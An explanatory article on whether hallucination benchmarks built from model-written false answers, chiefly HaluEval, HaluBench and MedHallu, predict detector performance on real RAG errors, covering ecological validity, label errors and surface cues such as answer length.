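# Why hallucination benchmarks made by rewriting facts may not predict performance on deployed systems

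## What hallucination benchmarks measure and what ecological validity means

In work on language models, a hallucination is a statement in a model's output that contradicts the model's source, is not supported by it, or is factually false. A hallucination benchmark is a collection of model answers labeled by whether they contain such a statement. Researchers use these benchmarks to test hallucination detectors, which are programs that flag bad answers automatically. In some benchmarks, of which HaluEval (2023) is the best known, a model was deliberately prompted to write false but plausible answers. Detectors can do very well on these answers, but it is unclear how well this predicts their performance on the errors a deployed system makes in ordinary use.

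Suppose a company has an assistant that answers staff questions from the company's own manuals. The assistant is a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system: a search component fetches passages that match the question, and a language model writes an answer from them. Some answers are wrong, so the team compares published scores for hallucination detectors, installs the highest-scoring one and sends every answer it flags to a human. But those scores came from tests on other questions, other documents and other models' errors. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) describes the same problem for engineers who put small models on phones and laptops, when nearly all the published evidence comes from larger models at full numerical precision. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark that covers many kinds of generation task, warns against treating its scores as proof that a system is safe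 to deploy and advises users to also validate on their own task.

### Hallucinations and the detectors that look for them

*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a meta-study of hallucination detection, defines faithfulness as support from the text the system has in front of it, and factuality as agreement with what is true of the world at a given time. If a product manual gives the warranty as 24 months but the company has since extended it to 36, an assistant that answers "24 months" is faithful to the manual but factually wrong, while "36 months" would be correct but unfaithful. For a RAG system, faithfulness is usually more practical to check because the retrieved passages are at hand. Checking it also catches factual errors only if those passages are accurate, which *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes for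 its own RAG benchmark.

An answer is unfaithful if it contradicts its source or adds claims the source doesn't support. If a manual lists 24 months and doesn't mention water damage, "12 months" is a contradiction and "24 months, including water damage" is an unsupported addition. Chen and colleagues call these intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. Many benchmarks label answers only as "hallucinated" or "not hallucinated", so their scores can't show that a detector catches contradictions but misses additions.

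A detector takes at least the answer as input, and usually the question and the evidence too. The simplest kind is an LLM judge, a language model prompted to decide whether the evidence supports the answer. Other detectors don't use the evidence. Some have the model answer the same question several times and measure how much the answers disagree. A model can repeat the same error each time, so self-consistency is only an indirect sign of factual support, as Belikova and Rykov point out. Others use the probabilities and internal activations of the model that wrote the answer, which requires access to that model.

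The output is a yes or no, a marked stretch of text, or, most often, a number. To turn a number into a decision, someone must pick a threshold above which the system flags the answer.

### What the scores mean

A test in *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of hallucinations in scientific peer reviews, shows how the usual metrics relate to each other. The test used 1,161 authentic reviews from the NeurIPS 2024 conference, in which annotators found 20 genuine errors. Reviewers made these errors, not a RAG system, but the metrics are calculated the same way. The detector, a version of the language model Qwen3-32B with extra training on synthetic errors, caught all 20 but also flagged 22.1% of the cases without errors. The table below gives the approximate counts, assuming one error per review.

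| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an error | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Contains no error | 252 | 889 | 1,141 |

Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of errors that the detector flags, here 20 out of 20. The false positive rate is the share of sound reviews that it flags, here 252 out of 1,141. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 20 out of 272, or about 7%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.14.

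On a balanced test set of 1,000 bad reviews and 1,000 good ones, the same detector, with both error rates unchanged, would flag all 1,000 bad reviews and 221 good ones. Its precision would rise to 82% and its F1 to 0.90 solely because of the change in prevalence, the share of cases that contain an error. Balanced test sets are common because they are convenient, but a team can learn little from an F1 measured on one about how many false alarms it will face when errors are rare. This is true even if every error in the test set is natural.

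AUROC avoids the problem. It is the chance that a detector gives a random hallucinated answer a higher score than a random correct one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ordering. If two hallucinated answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the hallucinated answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairings, so the AUROC is about 0.83. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026), an audit of detection methods, uses AUROC as its main metric because it needs no threshold and does not change with class balance. However, the team cannot work out from AUROC alone how many of its flags will be right.

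### Ecological validity and its neighbours

*The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) traces the term "ecological validity" to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who introduced it in the 1940s. He used it more narrowly than most people do now, to mean the correlation between a cue that reaches the senses and the thing in the world that the cue indicates. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* gives the example of an observer who guesses a stranger's age. If the observer goes by grey hair, say, the ecological validity of grey hair is its correlation with actual age. How heavily the observer relies on grey hair is a separate quantity, which Brunswik called cue utilization.

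The older meaning of ecological validity fits hallucination detectors fairly well. If the false answers in a test set tend to be longer than the true ones, length is a valid cue within that set, and a detector may come to rely on it. The same correlation may not hold for the answers the company's assistant gives.

Today, "ecological validity" means something closer to another of Brunswik's ideas, representative design. He complained that psychologists sampled their subjects carefully so that they could generalise to a population, but picked their stimuli by hand. According to *Keep it real*, an article on experimental control in neuroscience, he objected because hand-picked conditions tend to create relationships between variables that do not occur in nature. He wanted researchers to name a target environment first and then sample situations from it, as they sample people from a population.

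De Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020), in *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces*, applied the modern sense of ecological validity to language technology. They define it as the degree to which findings generalise to naturally occurring scenarios, and list five common ways in which benchmarks fall short, including synthetic language, artificial tasks and the absence of the people who would use the system. One of their examples is a large dataset of questions about images. The task was meant partly to help blind people, but sighted workers wrote the questions and were told to stump a "smart robot". A later project that gathered questions from blind people showed how much this had mattered.

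*AvalancheBench* (Kłeczek, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for data-analysis agents, checks realism by showing experts pairs of documents, one generated and one written by a human, and revising the generator until the experts can barely tell which is which. This check is sensible, but a trained classifier may still easily detect patterns too faint for a human reader to notice.

Ecological validity is different from construct validity and external validity. Construct validity is about whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the target phenomenon. A hallucination benchmark that a word counter can pass has poor construct validity, because a high score is no evidence of checking facts. The paper's review of 445 language-model benchmarks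 found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks and about 41% used constructed tasks at least in part. Just over half of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. External validity is about whether a result carries over to other people, tasks and situations. A ranking of detectors that holds for news questions but not for medical ones lacks external validity, even if both sets of errors are natural.

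Authors disagree about how construct, external and ecological validity relate. Bean and colleagues treat ecological validity as one aspect of construct validity, while de Vries and colleagues treat it as a special case of external validity. This choice matters less than the fact that a study can have realistic materials without generalizable results, or the reverse. Banaji and Crowder (1989) argued this in *The Bankruptcy of Everyday Memory*, against colleagues who wanted to move memory research out of the laboratory. They cite early experiments on whether people remember pleasant things better than unpleasant ones. Studies of real Christmas-holiday memories tended to find that they do, while studies with laboratory materials tended to find that people remember both better than neutral material. The holiday studies used the more lifelike method but were misleading, because people may go over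 happy holidays more often in their minds, which confounds the comparison.

By their argument, having a model write false answers to order is a defect in a benchmark only if it changes what can be concluded from the detectors' results about the setting of interest. Holleman and colleagues draw a compatible lesson from their own critique, which is that researchers should specify the context they care about instead of appealing vaguely to the "real world". Here the context is a RAG system in use, including its documents, its users' questions and the errors its model makes in answering them.

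### A score belongs to a detector and a benchmark together

Belikova and Rykov put the dependence on context into a formula. Write $d$ for a detector and $B$ for a benchmark. Then the score is

$$S(d;B)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,E,\ell)\sim D_B}\left[\mu_B(\hat{\ell},\ell)\right],\qquad \hat{\ell}=\Pi_{B\leftarrow d}\big(d(x,y,E)\big).$$

To compute $S$, we draw cases from the benchmark's distribution $D_B$, each with an input $x$, an answer $y$, the available evidence $E$ and the correct label $\ell$. We run the detector on $x$, $y$ and $E$, then use $\Pi$ to convert its output into the form the benchmark expects, for instance by applying a threshold. We compare the result with $\ell$ using the metric $\mu_B$ and average over cases. If $\mu_B$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, $S$ is accuracy. F1 and AUROC are not averages over single cases, so the formula fits them loosely, but they depend on the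 cases and labels just as much. $S$ is therefore defined only for a detector paired with a benchmark.

Wrong labels alone can make a benchmark score meaningless. Mittal and Mittal ran four detectors on a trivia dataset and got AUROCs between 0.69 and 0.89. On a second dataset, labelled automatically by word overlap with reference answers, the same detectors scored between 0.46 and 0.59, close to chance. The automatic labeller marked about 60% of the answers correct, although published accuracy for models of that size is below 30%. Because the dataset and the labeller both changed, the comparison doesn't isolate the labeller's effect, but the implausibly high accuracy suggests that the labels were the problem.

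For the distribution of cases, the main thing Belikova and Rykov ask about is provenance, meaning how the errors got into the benchmark. They distinguish three origins:

- **Natural.** A model does its intended task and annotators look for errors afterwards, as in RAGTruth, a set of responses from RAG tasks. Chen and colleagues call such errors "organic".
- **Semi-natural.** The errors are genuine, but the builders arrange conditions that make them likely. For PsiloQA the builders withheld the context that a model needed to answer the questions.
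- **Synthetic.** The builders create the error directly. HaluEval's prompted hallucinations belong here, and so do benchmarks whose builders alter individual facts in a correct text.

The distinction between organic and semi-natural errors is not always clear. To get more errors out of limited annotation time, Chen and colleagues selected questions on which one large model's answer shared few words with the reference answer. They count the resulting errors as organic because nobody altered the text, but the selection makes errors more common than they would be in actual use, so the set could arguably be called semi-natural.

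Benchmark builders use synthetic errors partly because natural hallucinations are infrequent and unpredictable, vary between models, and are expensive to annotate (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*). Builders who insert an error themselves also know exactly where it is.

### The question in testable form

Face recognition researchers have also had to choose between artificial and natural test material. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) proposes that scores on a test set of synthetic faces should correlate with scores on real photographs. Even if the absolute scores differ, the synthetic set must at least rank the systems in the same order. An equivalent test for hallucination detectors would score several of them on both prompted hallucinations and the natural errors of RAG systems, then check whether the first set of scores predicts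 the second. If every detector scores 0.2 lower on natural errors, a team can still use the benchmark to choose the best one, but may wrongly conclude that it is good enough to use.

Spearman's rank correlation measures agreement in order. For $n$ detectors, with $d_i$ now the difference between detector $i$'s two ranks, it is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

which gives 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The trivia results of Mittal and Mittal make a compact example. Their four detectors judged answers from two small models to the same kind of question, with no retrieved documents.

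| Detector | AUROC, Llama-3.2-3B (rank) | AUROC, Qwen2.5-3B (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap between repeated answers | 0.836 (1) | 0.873 (3) |
| Contradiction between repeated answers | 0.723 (2) | 0.856 (4) |
| Token probabilities | 0.718 (3) | 0.887 (2) |
| Spread of meaning across repeated answers | 0.691 (4) | 0.892 (1) |

The rank differences are −2, −2, 1 and 3, which gives $\rho = -0.8$. Mittal and Mittal conclude that the ranking inverts from one model to the other, but the evidence is weak. One model answered only 12 of 200 questions correctly and the other only 5, so each AUROC depends on very few correct answers, and the confidence intervals overlap heavily. With four detectors, a random ordering would also give a correlation of −0.8 or lower one time in six.

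Still, both columns contain natural errors, and the example shows that rankings can shift from one set of natural errors to another. A poor match between prompted and natural errors is evidence against prompting only if it is worse than the match between two natural sets.

Two benchmarks also seldom differ only in how their hallucinations were produced. According to figures from Chen and colleagues, half of the answers in HaluEval's question-answering part are hallucinated and the median context is 321 characters long. In the corresponding part of RAGTruth, 29% are hallucinated and the median context is about 1,200 characters. A detector may do worse on RAGTruth because the hallucinations are natural, because the documents are longer or, if the metric is F1, simply because fewer of the answers are hallucinated. To isolate the effect of prompting a model to hallucinate, an experiment has to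 hold context length and label quality fixed, and either match the share of hallucinated answers or use a metric that does not depend on it.

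## How a language model is prompted to write false answers

ChatGPT wrote nearly all of the false answers in *HaluEval* on request. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) took 30,000 existing examples with known correct answers and had the model write a false answer for each. They also collected 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses and hired people to look for errors in them. Scores on the two parts mean quite different things, and some later papers have confused them.

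### From a true answer to a false one

The 30,000 examples come equally from three datasets. HotpotQA has questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia, OpenDialKG has conversations that draw on a store of facts, and CNN/Daily Mail has news articles with summaries. In the question-answering part, ChatGPT receives a background passage, a question and the right answer, and must write a different answer instead of trying to answer the question correctly.

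The instruction first assigns ChatGPT the role of "hallucination answer generator" and asks for an answer that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect". It then describes several kinds of error, with demonstrations of each. According to the passage in one demonstration, drivers can reach Zilpo Road, a scenic byway near Morehead, Kentucky, by U.S. Highway 60, and Morehead lies on "US 60 (the historic Midland Trail)". The question asks for the highway that leads to Zilpo Road and also goes by the name Midland Trail. The right answer is "U.S. Highway 60" and the false one is "U.S. Highway 70". Anyone with the passage can see the mistake immediately, but anyone without it would have to know Kentucky's roads to notice it.

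The kinds of error depend on the task:

| Task | Error patterns in the instruction |
|---|---|
| Question answering | Contradicts the passage or invents facts; misunderstands the question; is too general or too specific; does not follow from the passage |
| Dialogue | Replaces the right entity with a very similar one, with a dissimilar one, or with one of a different type |
| Summarization | Adds true information that the document does not support; adds false information; contradicts the document |

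The instruction also limits a false answer to "about 5 more words than" the right one. Summaries have the same limit, but dialogue responses have none. Five extra words can still make an answer much longer when the right one is a single name, and *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of hallucination detectors, found that HaluEval's hallucinated answers tend to be longer than the right ones.

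ChatGPT writes two candidates for every example. For the first, Li and colleagues give it the whole instruction at once, which they call the one-pass method. For the second, they give it the instruction piece by piece over a conversation before asking for an answer. They hoped the two methods would produce different kinds of mistakes.

ChatGPT is then prompted to act as a judge and choose the "best and correct answer" from the candidates, and its choice goes into the benchmark. Each demonstration in the prompt pairs a right answer with a false one and picks the right one, such as Highway 60 over Highway 70. In the real task, however, both options are supposed to be false. Li and colleagues expected the demonstrations to lead the model to pick the false answer closest to the truth, and therefore hardest to detect.

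### Who wrote what

In one finished item, the question is which political party the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972 belonged to. The right answer is "Conservative" and the false one is "Labour Party". ChatGPT wrote the false answer by changing the right one, a short reference answer from a question-answering dataset. No RAG system tried to answer the question, so the false answer is not an error that a RAG system made.

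The right answers all come from the source datasets and the false ones all come from ChatGPT. If the labels are right, then, an answer is false exactly when ChatGPT wrote it. A detector trained on such pairs could learn either to check facts or to recognize ChatGPT's writing, and its score on more pairs of the same kind wouldn't show which it had learned.

Some studies that use HaluEval do not test on its false answers. *CHORD* (2026), a detection method that compares the outputs of several models, takes the passages and questions from the question-answering part but has language models write new answers. The models never see the stored false answer, which serves only as a reference for the evaluation, so the errors in that experiment are natural even though the dataset's name is the same.

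### The responses that people labelled

For the other part of HaluEval, Li and colleagues began with 52,000 user instructions from Alpaca, a dataset for training models to follow instructions. They had ChatGPT answer each one three times and measured the responses' similarity with BERTScore. They kept the 5,000 instructions whose responses were least similar, since disagreement can be a sign of hallucination.

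Three people labelled each response, using a search engine where necessary, and the majority label was final. They marked a response as hallucinated if it contained unverifiable, false or irrelevant material. Agreement was high, with a Fleiss's kappa (which corrects for chance agreement) of 0.81. They found hallucinations in 977 responses, or 19.5%.

In one of these responses, to a request for the oldest photo of a cat, ChatGPT names a daguerreotype called "Cat with Blue Ribbon" and attributes it to the photographer Antoine Claudet in 1840. The labellers could not verify this. ChatGPT was not told to invent the picture, but the researchers selected instructions on which its responses were unstable, so these errors are semi-natural, as defined earlier. This selection also probably makes the 19.5% higher than ChatGPT's error rate on the full set of instructions. Because ChatGPT had no documents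 to work from, the responses are only indirect evidence about RAG systems.

*HALT-RAG* (2025), which presents a detector for RAG output, praises HaluEval's "human-annotated nature" but tests on question answering, dialogue and summarization, the three parts in which ChatGPT wrote the false items and people did not label them. *aiXamine* (2025), a safety test suite, wrongly says that the same three parts were built by selecting responses with low similarity. Li and colleagues did that only for the 5,000 general instructions. Either description would lead a reader to think that HaluEval's machine-written items were closer to natural errors than they are.

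A successor, HaluEval 2.0 (2024), drops the prompted answers. *HalluLens* (2025), another hallucination benchmark, describes it as a set of 8,770 questions in areas such as biomedicine and finance, with scores for the answers that models give. Its two metrics are the proportion of statements in each response that are hallucinated and the proportion of responses with at least one hallucinated statement. Its builders favoured questions that models were likely to get wrong.

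### The scores from 2023

Li and colleagues tested language models as judges by showing them either the true or the false version of each HaluEval item, chosen at random, and asking whether it contained a hallucination. ChatGPT was right 62.59% of the time on question answering, 72.40% on dialogue and 58.53% on summarization. On question answering, Claude 2 reached 69.78%, while GPT-3 got 49.21%, no better than chance. These models are long out of date, but HaluEval became known as a hard benchmark because of their scores.

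The paper's explanation is that the false items closely resemble the true ones and differ only in the key facts. It reports that ChatGPT's accuracy on question answering fell to 49.19% when the model was also given the true answer for comparison, and interprets the drop as a sign that the two answers were too similar for the model to tell apart.

Similarity probably explains only some of the judge's errors. In the main question-answering test, the judge saw the question and the answer without the passage. For the Zilpo Road question, it would have had to recall the correct highway. When Li and colleagues supplied relevant knowledge, accuracy rose from 62.59% to 76.83%. Accuracy also depended on how strong the judge was. In *Lynx*, Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024) gave the passages to several models. With the same prompt, GPT-4o was 87.9% accurate on HaluEval's question-answering items,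 and GPT-3.5-Turbo was 62.2% accurate.

Accuracy also doesn't show which kind of mistakes a judge makes. On question answering, ChatGPT's accuracy of 62.59% on 10,000 items means it made about 3,741 mistakes. Li and colleagues report that 3,109 of these were false answers it failed to flag, so the other 632 or so must have been true answers it flagged. If half the items were false, ChatGPT flagged about 38% of the false answers and 13% of the true ones. The same calculation for dialogue gives about 82% and 37%. ChatGPT therefore flagged answers much less often in question answering than in dialogue, which could matter more to a company choosing a detector than the ten-point gap in accuracy.

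The scores on the 5,000 human-labelled responses can't show whether natural errors are easier to detect than prompted ones. ChatGPT scored 79.44%, and two older OpenAI models scored 80.40% and 80.42%. All three scored lower than a judge that always replied "no hallucination", which would have scored 80.46% because that is the share of responses without one. The paper also gives ChatGPT's accuracy as 86.22% in a second table, for what seems to be the same test.

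Alpaca, a small open model, scored 6.68% on question answering, far below chance. Ravi and colleagues found that Llama-2-13B-Chat, which scored 3.3% on their benchmark, was not giving its verdict in the required format. Alpaca may well have had the same problem, in which case we can learn very little about hallucinations from its score.

### Other ways of making errors

Before HaluEval, researchers had tried altering true text one piece at a time. *A Token-level Reference-free Hallucination Detection Benchmark for Free-form Text Generation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced HADES, a dataset built from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. The researchers left the first two sentences of each text unchanged and masked random words or names in the rest. BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, then replaced the masked words with different ones. The researchers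 made 20 altered versions of each text and kept the one that a second model, GPT-2, scored as most fluent.

Human annotators decided whether each altered phrase was a hallucination by comparing it with the original. In one text about a plot in wartime Germany, BERT changed "working in" to "employed by", which the annotators accepted as consistent. It also changed a plan to "disarm" the SS into a plan "to directly attack" it, which they marked as a hallucination. At least four annotators judged each phrase, and Liu and colleagues kept the 10,954 of 12,719 cases on which the annotators reached consensus.

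BERT wrote both the hallucinated phrases and the acceptable ones in HADES, so authorship is not confounded with truth as it is in HaluEval. But the errors in HADES don't much resemble those of a RAG system, because BERT was filling gaps in encyclopedia articles rather than answering questions, and it usually replaced a single word. The HADES team first tried to label text that GPT-3 wrote freely, but annotators struggled to agree without an original to compare it with.

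For HaluBench, the benchmark they released with their Lynx detector, Ravi and colleagues gave GPT-4o a question, its correct answer and the supporting text, and asked how to change the answer "subtly such that it would be wrong". One source passage describes a football game in which a Kansas City kicker made a 42-yard field goal and a Rams kicker made a 41-yard one. The question is which team had the longest field goal, and the altered answer is "Rams". A judge has to find both kicks and compare them to detect this error, so it may be harder to catch than many errors that consist of a wrong name.

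Only four of HaluBench's six parts use this method. The other two come from HaluEval and from RAGTruth, a collection of natural RAG errors.

| Part of HaluBench | Items | Origin of the false answers | Agreement in human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 1,000 | GPT-4o altered correct answers | 0.92 |
| FinanceBench (company filings) | 1,000 | GPT-4o altered correct answers | 0.90 |
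| COVID-QA (scientific articles) | 1,000 | GPT-4o altered correct answers | 0.96 |
| PubMedQA (medical abstracts) | 1,000 | GPT-4o altered correct answers | 0.96 |
| HaluEval question answering | 10,000 | ChatGPT wrote them to order | Not checked |
| RAGTruth test set | 900 | Natural errors | Not checked |

These sizes add up to 14,900, although *Hybrid Retrieval for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Mala, Gezici and Giannotti, 2025) gives the total as 13,867. On either count, RAGTruth supplies only 6% or 7% of the items. It contains 160 hallucinations, compared with 2,000 in the four altered parts alone. A detector's overall accuracy on HaluBench therefore mostly measures how well it handles errors that models were prompted to write, even though the financial and medical documents are realistic and Ravi and colleagues describe the benchmark as drawing on "real-world domains".

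*MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) goes further than the others in trying to make false answers hard to detect. It took 10,000 medical questions from PubMedQA and used the model Qwen2.5-14B to write a false answer to each. The model was given the true answer and the research context, and its false answer had to be within 10% of the true answer's length. Three other models, without the context, then chose which of the two answers was more accurate. A false answer passed if at least one of them chose it, and counted as "hard" if all three did.

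When an answer failed, GPT-4o mini gave feedback on what made it easy to detect, such as artificial-looking wording, and the generator tried again. If repeated attempts failed, the researchers used the candidate most similar to the true answer. The length rule and the feedback address weaknesses of HaluEval, but whether an answer is true still correlates with who wrote it, because Qwen wrote only the false ones. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests for language models, still uses MedHallu.

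### Does the instruction guarantee the label?

The labels on HaluEval's machine-written items rest on the assumption that ChatGPT wrote a false answer whenever it was told to. Chen and colleagues call this an illusion of control. A model may fail to follow the instruction and write a correct answer, which is then labeled "hallucinated". An item labeled "correct" may also contain an unnoticed error.

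HADES gives some idea of how often altering a text fails to make it wrong. In the early rounds of annotation, people judged about 90% of BERT's changes to be hallucinations, so roughly one in ten failed. BERT was not instructed to introduce errors, so a model that is should fail less often. For HaluBench, experts checked 50 items from each of the four altered parts, and the agreement scores in the table imply that they disagreed with 13 of the 200 labels, or 6.5%. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 11%. The check covered original answers as well as altered ones, so not all 13 were necessarily failures by GPT-4o.

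The *Lynx* paper includes a probable failure among its examples of hallucinations. The question is what kind of test can diagnose COVID-19. The passage describes an rRT-PCR test that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention developed "to diagnose COVID-19", and the supposedly hallucinated answer is "rRT-PCR test". Either this item has the wrong label or a correct answer ended up in the wrong table.

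HaluEval's filter could increase the share of items whose supposedly false answer is actually correct. ChatGPT is given two candidate answers and told to choose the correct one, which is kept, so if one candidate is correct, ChatGPT should choose it. Suppose ChatGPT fails to write a false answer 5% of the time, independently for each candidate, and the filter always prefers a correct answer. Then $1-0.95^2$, or nearly 10%, of the final items would have the wrong label. The 5% is only an illustration, but the filter tends to increase mislabeling whatever the true rate is. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the generated samples still need quality control.

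MedHallu has a similar weakness. The models may well vote for a "false" answer that is actually right, so mislabelled items may end up in the "hard" category. The fallback rule is even riskier because it picks the candidate closest to the correct answer from those that have already failed the checks.

Pandit and colleagues do test whether a false answer differs in meaning from the true one. They use a classifier that estimates whether one text implies another. For a false answer $H$ and a true answer $G$, they compute

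$$\mathcal{E}(H,G)=\min\big(\mathrm{NLI}(H\to G),\ \mathrm{NLI}(G\to H)\big)$$

and keep $H$ only if the result is below 0.75. This removes paraphrases, where each text implies the other and both scores are high. It does not remove answers that are true but incomplete. One of the paper's own examples of a hallucination answers the question of how penicillin treats strep throat with "Penicillin kills bacteria." A full explanation would imply that sentence, but the sentence would not imply the full explanation. If the two scores were 0.95 and 0.05, the minimum would be 0.05 and the answer would pass easily.

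"Penicillin kills bacteria" is a poor answer but a true statement. Another example replies to a question about vitamin C and sepsis with true but irrelevant facts about vitamin C. Misreading the question in this way is the most common type of error in MedHallu, at 76% of the dataset. Incomplete answers were the hardest type for a small Qwen model to detect, at 54%, compared with 76.6% for fabricated evidence. Pandit and colleagues conclude that models struggle with partial information. The detector may also have been right in some cases not to call a true statement a hallucination.

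Some of the answers labeled false in HaluEval may also be true. Li and colleagues count 5,102 of the 10,000 false answers in the question-answering part under the "too general or too specific" pattern, and an answer can be too general but still true. Their counts are unreliable, however. They report that ChatGPT missed 3,106 summaries of the first pattern, but they list only 2,614 such summaries in the whole dataset.

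Errors in the "correct" items are harder to notice because nobody was looking for them. One demonstration in the summarization instruction uses a news report about a chameleon found in Marl Park. The summary labeled correct places the animal in Cardiff Bay and the hallucinated one places it in a Cardiff park, but the document in the instruction never mentions Cardiff, so judged strictly, both summaries contain unsupported information. The "correct" summary came from an existing dataset, which shows that human-written references can also fail a faithfulness test.

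There seems to be no published count of HaluEval's label errors. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025), a comparison of hallucination detectors, comes closest. It used the four altered parts of HaluBench and left out the rest, which by elimination are HaluEval and RAGTruth, because of annotation errors. The paper doesn't count the errors, and its code comes from Cleanlab, a company whose own detector is in the comparison. If the paper is right about the errors, they also affect RAGTruth, where the hallucinations are natural and people supplied the labels.

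Even when a model's errors arise naturally, a person or an automatic method still has to decide which answers are wrong. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) examines datasets in which models answer questions and an automatic method labels the answers. Some methods check whether an answer is faithful to the reference answer and others check whether it is factually correct, so they give different labels to an answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference.

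If 5% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, a detector that judged every answer correctly would score only 95%. On HaluEval, a detector that recognizes ChatGPT's style could score higher than one that judged every answer correctly, because ChatGPT also wrote the answers that are wrongly labelled false. A score close to 100% on such a benchmark would therefore be a reason to suspect that the detector is not checking facts.

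## Surface cues that separate the false answers from the true ones

Labeling every answer longer than 27 characters as hallucinated, without looking at the question or passage, correctly classifies 93.3% of the answers in HaluEval's question-answering part. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) lists the best length cutoff for each part of HaluEval in which ChatGPT wrote the false items, alongside the accuracy Li and colleagues had reported for GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, did the analysis with Mark Kurzeja.

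| Part of HaluEval | Best length cutoff, as published | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 93.3% | 62.6% |
| Dialogue | 82.6% | 72.4% |
| Summarization | 67.4% | 58.5% |

### How a length cutoff works

Suppose a benchmark has four questions, each with one true and one false answer. The numbers in brackets are lengths in characters.

| Question | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
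| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra (8) | The capital of Australia is Sydney. (35) |
| Who wrote *Emma*? | Jane Austen (11) | Charlotte Brontë wrote the novel Emma. (38) |
| When did the *Titanic* sink? | 1912 (4) | 1915 (4) |
| What does NASA stand for? | National Aeronautics and Space Administration (45) | National Astronomy and Space Administration (43) |

With a cutoff of 27, the program labels six of the eight answers correctly. It misses "1915" and wrongly flags NASA's full name. With a cutoff of 40, it labels only four correctly. Any cutoff from 11 to 34 produces six correct labels and no cutoff does better, so the best accuracy is 75%.

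TurnTrout's percentages are maximums of this kind, since the cutoff was chosen using the same answers it then labels. They are therefore best cases, though fitting a single number to thousands of answers leaves little room for overfitting. The comparison with GPT-3.5 is also unfair because the cutoff was chosen using the labels, while GPT-3.5 judged each answer without the labels or the passage. Still, GPT-4o's 87.9% with the passages is lower than the cutoff's score.

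An older paper allows a check on the 93.3%. When true and false answers are equally common, the accuracy of a cutoff $c$ on answers of length $L$ is

$$A(c)=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(L>c\mid \text{false})+P(L\le c\mid \text{true})\big].$$

*Chainpoll* (2023), which introduced a detection method, found that 90% of the true answers had fewer than 25 characters, compared with 5% of the false ones. Labeling only answers below that length as true would give an accuracy of $(0.95+0.90)/2$, or 92.5%, very close to TurnTrout's figure. True answers averaged 14 characters and false ones 66. *Chainpoll* excluded HaluEval from its tests because of this gap. It mistakenly describes the true answers as ordinary ChatGPT output, when they are reference answers from HotpotQA, but the error doesn't affect the lengths.

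The cutoffs in the other two rows of TurnTrout's results seem to be swapped. They are listed as 284 characters for dialogue and 100 for summaries. A plot in *The Illusion of Progress* has a length axis marked up to 200 for HaluEval's dialogue responses and from 250 to 750 for its summaries. A cutoff of 284 would therefore pass nearly every dialogue response, and a cutoff of 100 would flag nearly every summary, so neither could do much better than chance.

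The accuracies may well have been swapped along with the cutoffs, since each accuracy comes from the same search as its cutoff. TurnTrout also says that false summaries are almost always far longer than true ones, while false dialogue responses only tend to be longer, so 82.6% fits summaries better than dialogue. If the accuracies were swapped, classifying by length is 24 points more accurate than GPT-3.5 on summaries but 5 points less accurate on dialogue. The swap would not affect the question-answering result.

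The examples in the HaluEval paper don't show this pattern. "U.S. Highway 60" and "U.S. Highway 70" have 15 characters each, "Conservative" and "Labour Party" have 12 each, and the 27-character cutoff would pass all four.

### Where the cues come from

Length is the only cue that has been measured directly on HaluEval's answers. The others are more or less plausible inferences from the instructions given to ChatGPT and the printed examples.

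| Cue in the false answers | Likely cause | Status on HaluEval |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | Very short reference answers, and permission to add about five words | Gap measured, cause inferred |
| Full sentences instead of bare names or dates | ChatGPT's habit of answering in sentences | Inferred from lengths and examples |
| A model's style | ChatGPT wrote only the false items | Inferred |
| Words absent from the passage | Permission to fabricate | Inferred |
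| Repeated kinds of error | A fixed list of patterns with demonstrations | Frequencies reported, use by detectors untested |

The permission to add up to five words can't explain the whole gap in length. False answers in question answering are on average 52 characters longer than true ones. At about six characters per word, counting the space, that is eight or nine extra words, so ChatGPT must often have exceeded the limit. Summaries had the same limit, and five words add little to a text of several hundred characters. If false summaries are almost always much longer than true ones, ChatGPT evidently exceeded the limit there too.

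The habit of writing full sentences is a likelier explanation. One question in HaluEval's materials asks whether the New Orleans Outfall Canals are the same length as the Augusta Canal. A "yes" or "no" would answer it, but the false answer has 22 words and gives both lengths in miles and kilometers.

*Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) found a similar pattern in 15,443 pairs of answers about company filings. The hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. Every hallucinated answer had at least 28 words, while some faithful answers had only one, which suggests that many faithful answers were short extracts from the filings. By contrast, the presence of a number was nearly useless as a cue, because 71.1% of hallucinated answers and 66.9% of faithful ones contained one.

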